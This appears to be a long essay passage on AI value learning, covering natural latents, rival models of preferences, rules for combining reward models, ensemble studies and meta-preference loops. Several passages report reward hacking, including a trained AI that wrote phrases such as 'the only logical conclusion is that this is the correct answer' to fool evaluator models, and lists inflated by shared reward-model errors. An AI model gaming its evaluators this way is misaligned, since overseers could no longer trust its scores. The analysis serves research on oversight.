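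His answer is too quick, but the difficulty behind it is real. Her opinion after fifty years of thought might depend on whether she hears first about the copy that begs or about the thousand in step. If every sensible way of reflecting led her to the same opinion, it would be hard to deny that this opinion was correct in some useful sense. If different ways led to different opinions, someone would have to choose between them, and the original problem would return. Steiner expects an AI's conclusions to depend partly on its starting assumptions. It has to start with some, if only that it should learn the values of humans and not, say, those of evolution. Byrnes warns against letting the person decide afterwards, because an AI that aims for her approval in hindsight may get it by brainwashing her.

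### Concepts that different observers share

Some concepts may be less arbitrary than Steiner's examples suggest, even if nobody can show that values have one correct description. Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the world but agree on the probability of everything they can observe. These are the conditions for interpretive dependence. Wentworth and David Lorell have proved conditions under which a concept in Alice's model must also be in Bob's, perhaps under another name.

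Call two parts of what they observe $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as thermometer readings at opposite ends of a bath. A concept is a hidden variable, $\Lambda$, such as the temperature of the water. The theorem uses two conditions. *Mediation* means that once you know $\Lambda$, neither reading gives any more information about the other:

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0.$$

*Redundancy* means that either reading alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

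$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is the information that two variables share, and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about one, both in bits. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a well-mixed bath comes close to satisfying them.

If Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's mediates, then hers is a function of his. Suppose someone knows Bob's variable but is still uncertain about Alice's. Because Alice's variable follows from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would share information about it that Bob's variable doesn't account for. Mediation rules that out, so knowing Bob's variable must leave no uncertainty about Alice's. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept.

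The form that Wentworth and Lorell published in 2025 also covers concepts that meet the conditions only approximately. If mediation fails by $\delta$ bits and redundancy by at most $\varepsilon$ bits for each reading, the uncertainty left about Alice's variable is at most

$$\delta + 2\varepsilon.$$

They also proved that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

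In ordinary life, "Ben" meets the conditions fairly well. His face at breakfast and his voice on the telephone are each enough to identify him, and knowing that it was Ben accounts for much of what they have in common. So we could still expect an AI with a very different model of the world to have something that corresponds to him. After the copying, a listener on the telephone can still recognise Ben's character and memories, but can't tell which of the thousand copies is speaking unless they carry labels. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect observers to share the concept of Ben's character and memories than the concept of a particular copy.

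The AI can't tell from this which of them the woman cares about. She might care a great deal about a particular copy even if other people find the concept hard to track.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish wanting something from wanting to avoid it. Suppose one observer infers a reward function $R$ for the smoker and another infers $-R$. Each can calculate the other's function by changing the sign, so their two variables contain the same information and count as the same concept. Yet one observer will praise the AI for hiding the smoker's cigarettes and the other will blame it. Natural latents could therefore make the pointers problem much easier without making one verdict about an AI's behaviour correct.

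### Real patterns and conflicting preferences

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do, which need no hidden fact behind them. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a complete record of the behaviour, and someone who has noticed it can predict what will happen next better than someone who hasn't. On this view, a model of a person's desires that predicts badly has failed to find a real pattern.

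Two people can find different patterns in the same behaviour. Suppose two observers of the walker each correctly predict 27 of his 30 walks in a month, but miss different days. Both would make money betting against someone who guessed. Dennett thought there might then be no deeper fact about which observer had found the walker's real beliefs and desires. A third model might combine the two and get all 30 walks right, but it would be longer, and the walks themselves don't determine how much more accurate a model must be to justify an extra sentence.

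This is a claim about truth, close to Steiner's view. Dennett's two observers make different predictions, so part of their dispute is factual. Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly anti-rational reading of the smoker also presents a challenge to the view, because it is as short as the perfectly rational reading and predicts her behaviour equally well. Dennett's method avoids this problem by treating people as roughly rational from the start. That is sensible, but it is a normative assumption that doesn't come from the pattern in her behaviour.

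A realist can object that Dennett has left out the person's own view of what she wants. Steiner admits that his approach is almost aggressively third-person. He allows people their own stories about what they value, but thinks an outside observer should give a story weight only as far as impersonal facts support it. He also invites anyone who thinks they can detect true values to explain how their procedure models people, why that is a good way to do it, and how it compares with reasonable alternatives. This is a fair request, but a realist who can't yet meet it has shown only that she lacks access to the correct model, which isn't evidence that no correct model exists.

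Byrnes suggested that much of this would be clearer without rival models. He said Steiner could drop the word "model" from nearly everything he writes and say instead that a person has many preferences, which don't always agree, particularly in unfamiliar situations. Someone deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley, so that it kills one person instead of five, doesn't need two models of himself to notice that his dislike of killing conflicts with his desire to save lives.

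Steiner didn't object to the rewording, but he doubted that it made a deep point. He has in mind something like ten thousand overlapping descriptions of a mind, most of which don't bargain at all, while people who talk about conflicting parts of a mind usually imagine a couple of dozen distinct ones, perhaps bargaining with each other. One can describe a thermostat in several ways without supposing that it contains several agents. Similarly, he doesn't push the trolley lever one way for a while and then the other as a compromise between his two preferences.

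Byrnes answered that he studies the machinery that produces human motivation, while Steiner studies how an AI might model what humans want. This difference affects what could count as correct. If the smoker has both a craving and a wish to quit, there can be a true account of how strong each is and what triggers it. Two observers who each noticed only one of them would both be partly right. The rewording helps less with the copies of Ben, because the woman may not have a preference about copies yet, only several habits of thought that she could extend to them.

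Even where Byrnes's description fits perfectly, it doesn't determine what an AI should do. A complete and true list of what the man at the lever wants would include both his reluctance to kill and his wish to save lives, and an AI acting for him would still have to decide whether to pull the lever.

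## Can one choose well without a single true model?

An AI that acts for the man at the lever has to do something, even if it only leaves the lever alone. On Steiner's view, the choice of how such an AI models people can depend on how people want an AI to model them, and on how they want it to act where reasonable models disagree. The choice need not be a search for the one model that the evidence shows to be true.

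In Steiner's example, someone looking for the best possible meal makes ten models of his own tastes. Nine of them give a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the last gives it 1,000 out of 10. Steiner thinks most people would be tempted to try it. Suppose there is also an ordinary meal that all ten models give 7. The strange meal's average score is 101.8, so an AI that goes by averages will serve it. Its median and lowest scores are both 2, so an AI that goes by either of those will serve the ordinary meal.

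Steiner favours caution, and suggests giving more weight to the pessimistic scores or penalising disagreement between the models. Either would tend to keep the AI within the domain of validity, where the models roughly agree.

### Scores on different scales

A score of 1,000 out of 10 suggests that the tenth model isn't using the same scale as the others. Its scale is partly arbitrary, as with the scores for walks. Dividing all its scores by 100 or subtracting 6 from each wouldn't change even its ranking of gambles between meals. But either change can alter which meal the AI serves.

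| Change to the tenth model | Its scores (strange, ordinary) | By the average | By the median | By the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 and 7 | Strange (101.8 to 7) | Ordinary (7 to 2) | Ordinary (7 to 2) |
| Divide by 100 | 10 and 0.07 | Ordinary (6.3 to 2.8) | Ordinary (7 to 2) | Strange (2 to 0.07) |
| Subtract 6 | 994 and 1 | Strange (101.2 to 6.4) | Ordinary (7 to 2) | Strange (2 to 1) |

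So choosing by the minimum is cautious only if the models share a scale. Subtracting a constant from one model's scores doesn't affect the choice by averages, because both meals lose the same amount, but it can reverse the choice by the minimum. Neither change affects the choice by the median here, though shifting several models by different amounts could reverse it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI's answers. When a reward model is trained on comparisons, adding any constant to all its scores for a given prompt fits the data equally well, so medians and minimums across several reward models are meaningless. The researchers therefore changed the training so that the two scores in each comparison add up to roughly zero.

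Choosing by majority vote among the models would avoid the problem, since nine of the ten rate the ordinary meal as better on any scale. But a vote ignores how large a difference each model predicts between the options. If nine models predict that peanut sauce would slightly improve a dinner, and only the tenth includes the diner's allergy, a majority vote would still choose the sauce.

### Averaging without a true model

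Steiner argues that his kind of caution makes no sense for someone who believes in a true model. Such a person just doesn't know which model is true, and should update on the evidence and then average across the models, weighting each by its probability. Steiner doesn't believe in a true model, so he thinks he can use a different rule. However, there may be reasons to average even if no model is true, and someone who believes in a true model may still have reasons to be cautious.

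The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that gives a reason to average. He was thinking about a society, where nobody supposes that one citizen's preferences are the true ones. To apply the theorem here, put the ten models in place of the citizens, and let the options include gambles, such as a coin toss between two meals. Assume that each model ranks gambles by their expected score and that the AI's own ranking obeys the usual axioms of expected utility. Assume also that the AI respects unanimity, so that it is indifferent between two options if all the models are, and prefers one if they all do. The AI must then rank options by a weighted sum of the models' scores:

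$$W(x) = w_1U_1(x) + \dots + w_{10}U_{10}(x) + c,$$

where $U_i(x)$ is the expected score of option $x$ on model $i$, the $w_i$ are weights, none of which needs to be negative, and $c$ is a constant.

Because the AI respects unanimity, $W$ can depend only on the list of ten scores. A fair coin toss between two options has scores halfway between the two options' scores, and by the expected-utility axioms its $W$ is halfway between their $W$ values. If the coin is biased, the scores and $W$ are both averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. The only functions with this property are weighted sums plus a constant, so $W$ must be a weighted sum of the ten scores plus a constant.

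None of these assumptions refers to a true model. They are also closer to practice than they may seem. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF already assume that a reward or utility function represents a person's preferences well, and the theorem requires that kind of model.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so an AI can satisfy it and still serve the ordinary meal. If the other nine models share the remaining weight equally, the AI serves the strange meal only when the tenth model has more than about 0.5 percent of the total. But a small weight is weak protection against an AI that searches for extreme scores. At a weight of 0.4 percent, the AI switches to the strange meal once its score under the tenth model exceeds 1,252. Capping every model's scores at 10 would prevent the switch and still fit the theorem, though it would change how the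 tenth model ranks gambles.

Ranking options by their lowest score across models, by contrast, must violate one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose one model gives curry 10 and fish 0, and another gives curry 0 and fish 10. The lowest score is 0 for each dinner. But if the AI tosses a coin to choose between them, the expected score is 5 under each model, so the lowest is 5. The AI is therefore indifferent between curry and fish but prefers a coin toss to either, which the expected-utility axioms rule out. It may also keep tossing the coin and never serve dinner, because once the coin has landed on curry, the lowest score for curry is 0 again, while the lowest for another toss is 5.

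The AI could avoid this by first taking the lowest score for each dinner and then averaging over the coin toss, which would make the toss worth 0. But it would then serve plain toast, which scores 1 under both models, instead of tossing the coin, which scores 5 under both. That would violate unanimity.

A person may still have good reasons to want a cautious rule. She might accept that the AI will occasionally overrule all its models if this ensures that her dinner isn't dreadful according to any reasonable model. Those reasons come from her attitude to disagreement and risk, not from the absence of a true model, so Steiner needs a further argument for his caution.

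### Caution about a true model

Someone who believes in a true model can still doubt the 1,000. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler described the *optimiser's curse*, in which the option with the highest estimated value is likely to have been overestimated. The standard correction moves each estimate towards what such options are usually worth, and moves noisier estimates further.

Suppose that meals are worth 5 on average, with a variance of 4, and that both the meals' true values and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve. The ten scores for the strange meal differ so much that the error in their average has a variance of about 9,960. The corrected estimate is

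$$5 + \frac{4}{4 + 9{,}960}\,(101.8 - 5) \approx 5.04.$$

The models agree about the ordinary meal, so suppose the error in its estimate has a variance of only 1. Its corrected estimate is $5 + \tfrac45(7-5) = 6.6$, and the believer serves the ordinary meal.

If both estimates were equally noisy, the correction would lower the winner's expected score without changing which meal won. When a reader pointed this out, Steiner agreed but replied that the noise usually varies. Models tend to agree close to the data they were fitted to and can differ wildly further away, so the correction amounts to advice to stay close to the data. Elsewhere, he says a believer would have no reason for much the same caution.

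The correction depends on the bell curve. A believer who thinks that a few meals are a hundred times better than the rest should think it more likely that the strange meal is one of them. If she still thinks there is one chance in ten that it is worth 1,000, after every correction and on a scale she trusts, she should eat it. She would do even better to try a mouthful first, which is an easy way to settle any disagreement between the models about how much she will enjoy it. But tasting won't help if the models predict the same enjoyment and disagree only about whether enjoyment is what she wants from a meal.

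### Planning for the worst

Economists have worked out cautious rules in detail, mostly for uncertainty about facts. In *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, an agent has one utility function, $u$, but a whole set of probability distributions, $C$. It chooses the action $a$ whose worst expected utility is best:

$$\max_a \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)].$$

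The rule explains a familiar puzzle. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Offered £10 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50 percent likely in the second urn. But if people allow for anything from 30 to 70 percent red in the second urn, a bet on either colour there is worth only £3 in the worst case, compared with £5 for the first urn.

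Gilboa and Schmeidler keep most of the expected-utility axioms but allow an agent to prefer a mixture of two bets to either one alone, as the AI did with the coin toss between curry and fish. Their rule can apply even when there is a truth, since the second urn contains a definite number of red balls. Applying it to the ten models of taste requires the extra step of putting their results on a common scale, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent has one utility function, whereas the ten models may each have their own.

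Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted *robust control* from engineering to economics. Their planner has one model but doesn't fully trust it, so the planner imagines an opponent who can replace it with a worse one. The opponent pays a price that rises with the difference between the two models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use the same idea to combine the scores of several reward models. If $p$ is the distribution of scores for an answer, its robust score is

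$$\min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D(Q \,\|\, p) \right\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where $r$ is a score, $Q$ is the distribution the opponent chooses, $D$ is a standard measure of how much $Q$ differs from $p$, and $\beta$ sets the price. (This $\beta$ is not the rationality parameter from earlier sections.) With a very high price the opponent can do nothing and the result is the average. With a price near zero it is the minimum.

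A third common rule subtracts a penalty for variance from the average. It gives the same result if the scores follow a bell curve, but the meal scores don't. The table shows how much this matters for the strange meal; the ordinary meal always gets 7.

| Price $\beta$ | Robust score | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | −4,380 |
| 50 | 7.3 | −795 |
| 100 | 12.5 | −346 |
| 1,000 | 67.2 | 57.0 |
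| Unlimited | 101.8 | 101.8 |

With the robust score, the AI switches to the strange meal once $\beta$ passes about 47. With the variance penalty, it does not switch until about 473, and at low prices the meal's penalised score is far below the score that any of the ten models gives it. Hahami and colleagues warn that the models' scores could not justify such a result.

Someone still has to choose $\beta$. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to a number that developers already use in RLHF to keep an AI close to its original behaviour, though they acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes. They also derive an optimistic version of the formula, with the signs reversed, by treating the choice of an answer as Bayesian inference. At a $\beta$ of 1,000, the optimistic version gives the strange meal about 160, while the cautious version gives it 67. Both versions start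 from the same beliefs about the scores, so those beliefs alone don't determine how cautious to be.

### Tests with several reward models

Researchers have tried these rules on ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Most of the tests use an outside standard to decide which answers are actually good, so they can show whether a rule protects against errors, but not whether one can do without a true standard.

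*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the first study of ensembles for this purpose, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained five smaller reward models on its judgements, generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and let the ensemble pick the best. Combining the five scores by the average, the minimum or the variance penalty improved the gold score by up to about 30 percent compared with a single reward model. When the researchers made a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters, the improvement rose to as much as 75 percent. But using the average now led to overoptimisation, in which the gold score eventually fell as the ensemble's own score kept rising. The minimum and the variance penalty avoided this.

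Coste and colleagues also used the ensembles to train an AI by reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for departing from the original AI's behaviour. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, and the AI performed noticeably worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed much more about the answers of an AI trained to score highly with one of them. In a summarisation task, summaries chosen by an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models were compared with the original system's summaries. Another reward model rated the ensemble's choices higher 90 percent of the time. The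 figure was 87.3 percent when the five members shared their pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. Using the lowest of the members' scores worked less well overall than using their average.

Ensembles of reward models failed when all the members made the same mistake, which no rule for combining their scores can correct. Only about 8 percent of the answers in one set of training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning the AI wrote lists about half the time, because every reward model scored them highly. Summaries doubled in length in one task, while in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

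Later tests found how common shared mistakes are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined nine language models that judged the same items. If $J$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth as much as

$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The correlation here was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

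Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Each judge's score for an answer can be written as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. If the quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreement between the judges. If five reward models all give high scores to answers with lists, one can't tell from the scores whether people love lists or all five models are wrong.

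They also compared ways of combining five judges' scores for answers to school maths problems. None clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers. With 32 answers to choose from, averaging the scores picked a correct one for 10 percent of problems, using the lowest score did so for 10.8 percent, and the best single judge did so for 7.5 percent. The evidence is thin, because there were only 120 test problems and the AI that wrote the answers was right about 3 percent of the time. But using all five judges raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over the average for a single judge.

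Training for longer can make shared errors much worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained an AI on maths problems by asking a language model whether each solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The AI had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging over four evaluator models didn't prevent the collapse, because the AI found phrases that worked on most of them. Telling the evaluator the right answer in as few as 1 percent of cases largely prevented it.

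On Steiner's view, values have no answer key, unlike maths problems. Relative Goodhart compares models only with each other, so it can't reveal an error that all the models on the AI's list share. The best available substitute for an answer key is probably a person who reads the answers and complains that she asked a simple question and got a list. Steiner can count her complaint as another model, since he gives special weight to the models people find obvious when they talk about a matter. But the AI then needs a way to hear from her, and adding more models that learned from the same data won't provide one.

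### Letting people choose how an AI models them

Somebody also has to decide which models go on the list, what scales they use and how to combine them. Steiner would have the AI learn these choices from people, as meta-preferences. The AI starts with some model of a person, infers from it how she wants to be modelled, changes the model accordingly, and repeats. It could plan with a separate, more accurate model of the world, and use the model she approves of to work out what she wants.

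Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* uses the example of a smoker with a meta-preference against smoking. A small calculation about such a smoker shows how the loop can end in different places. Let $w$ be the weight an AI gives to what she says when calm, and $1 - w$ the weight it gives to what she does during a craving. When calm, she asks the AI to set $w$ to 0.9. During a craving, she turns off the reminders she set up earlier and tells the AI to take her as she is, which it interprets as a request to set $w$ to 0.1.

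Suppose the AI follows whichever request currently has more weight. If it starts at 0.6, it follows the calm request and moves to 0.9, where it hides the smoker's cigarettes. If it starts at 0.4, it follows the other request and moves to 0.1, where it buys them for her. Both end points are stable because, at each one, the smoker as the AI models her approves of that model.

If the AI instead blends the two requests in proportion to their current weights, then

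$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.$$

It moves from 0.6 to 0.58, then 0.564, and eventually to 0.5. The end point no longer depends on where the AI starts, but only because someone chose to blend the requests. The smoker might have a view on that choice too, and consulting her about it would start another loop. In an online discussion of *Partial solutions which likely do not work in the limit*, a defender of meta-preferences similarly argued that any process with a unique end point "puts its thumb on the scales" somewhere.

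Steiner regards the circularity as acceptable, and circular definitions can have definite answers. Google's original method of ranking web pages counted a page as important if important pages linked to it, and the calculation still settled on a ranking. A more serious worry is that an AI with a bad model can dismiss the evidence that would correct the model. If the AI treats what the smoker says when calm as mere politeness, it will treat her objection to this as politeness too. Steiner similarly describes how an AI with a bad model of people may take their reactions as confirmation. Its situation would look the same to it if its model were good.

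The defender of meta-preferences replied that many of the possible end points are good, and that any one of them seems wrong only if we assume there is a single right one. On this view, we need a process of reasoning that we trust by our own standards, and it will then lead somewhere fine. This fits Steiner's view that an AI's values only have to fall within an acceptable range. The critic answered that he was worried about starting a process that nobody understands, not about having several end points. He would more or less trust people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not a series of ever more powerful language models that each decided how to train the next. The defender conceded the point.

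The smoker is a harder case for this defence than either of them discussed, because her two end points lead to opposite treatment. It is difficult to call both fine when each is harmful to her by the other's standard. An AI could run the loop from many starting points, act on its own only where the results agree, as they would about serving her dinner, and otherwise ask her. But it would still have to decide which starting points to try, and whether to ask her on a Sunday or during a craving.

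Nobody has yet built or fully specified such a loop. When a reader asked Steiner whether his series formalised the process, he said it didn't, because a formal version would still contain undefined quantities that hide the hard problems.

### When every option is unfamiliar

The cautious choice was easy in the example with ten models because an ordinary meal was available. Byrnes's objection, that staying on familiar ground isn't always possible, applies when there is no such option. If a crop disease made the ordinary meal unavailable, the only alternative to the strange meal might be a new kind of bread, with scores between 3 and 6 across the models. An AI told to stay on familiar ground couldn't serve anything, but one that chose the option with the highest minimum score would serve the bread.

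So the objection defeats a ban on unfamiliar options but not a preference for the options about which models disagree least. That preference becomes less useful as the options become less familiar. If reasonable models disagree about every option, each option will probably get a very low score from at least one of them, and adding more models can lower the minimum score but never raise it. The AI's choices then depend on whichever models score unfamiliar options lowest.

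Byrnes also suggested that people trust their own future preferences in strange situations because they have no alternative. They might trust an AI for a similar reason if it was transparent and did human-like things for human-like reasons, or if it imitated human thinking. Steiner disagreed, saying he wouldn't trust his own judgement in a very strange situation, least of all one that something had picked *because* his judgement there was strange. He would expect a trustworthy AI to examine such situations and stay away from them. Byrnes agreed that situations picked for this reason are a serious problem. But some unfamiliar things, such as a new vaccine, weren't chosen to exploit a flaw in anyone's judgement.

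An AI that keeps to familiar plans can also miss the rare ones that would solve a hard problem. One proposal, the *quantiliser*, picks at random from the highest-scoring few percent of a set of ordinary plans, so that it rarely picks one that scores well only because of an error in the scoring. Steiner thinks that even picking from the top 1 percent is far too weak for problems that people find hard. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, and the scoring puts it in the top 1 percent, a quantiliser has one chance in 10,000 of picking it. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he acknowledges that avoiding large effects "can be a heavy cost" for anyone who wants large changes.

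*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls ensembles impractical because training a good reward model takes about as much computing power as training a language model. It proposes a cautious method that needs only one reward model. Coste and colleagues had thought ensembles needed fairly little computing power, since they only fine-tuned copies of an existing model. But Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, and pretraining takes most of the computing power.

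Caution in one stage of training can even cause trouble in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training reasoning models offline to stay closer to their original behaviour made them exploit undeserved rewards for unfamiliar answers more when they went on learning from new experience. Researchers often assume that such offline training makes the later learning safer.

A developer can also collect new ratings as the AI's behaviour changes, so that the ratings gradually cover behaviour that was unfamiliar. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this over four rounds, again with a gold reward model in place of people. The reward models became more robust with each round, especially when their training data included the ratings from all earlier rounds. The benefits shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

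The gold reward model stayed the same throughout, but people's preferences change. If an AI makes a woman's dinners slightly saltier every month, she may come to like salt. Her ratings will then show that she enjoys the food, but not whether she would have wanted the AI to change her taste.
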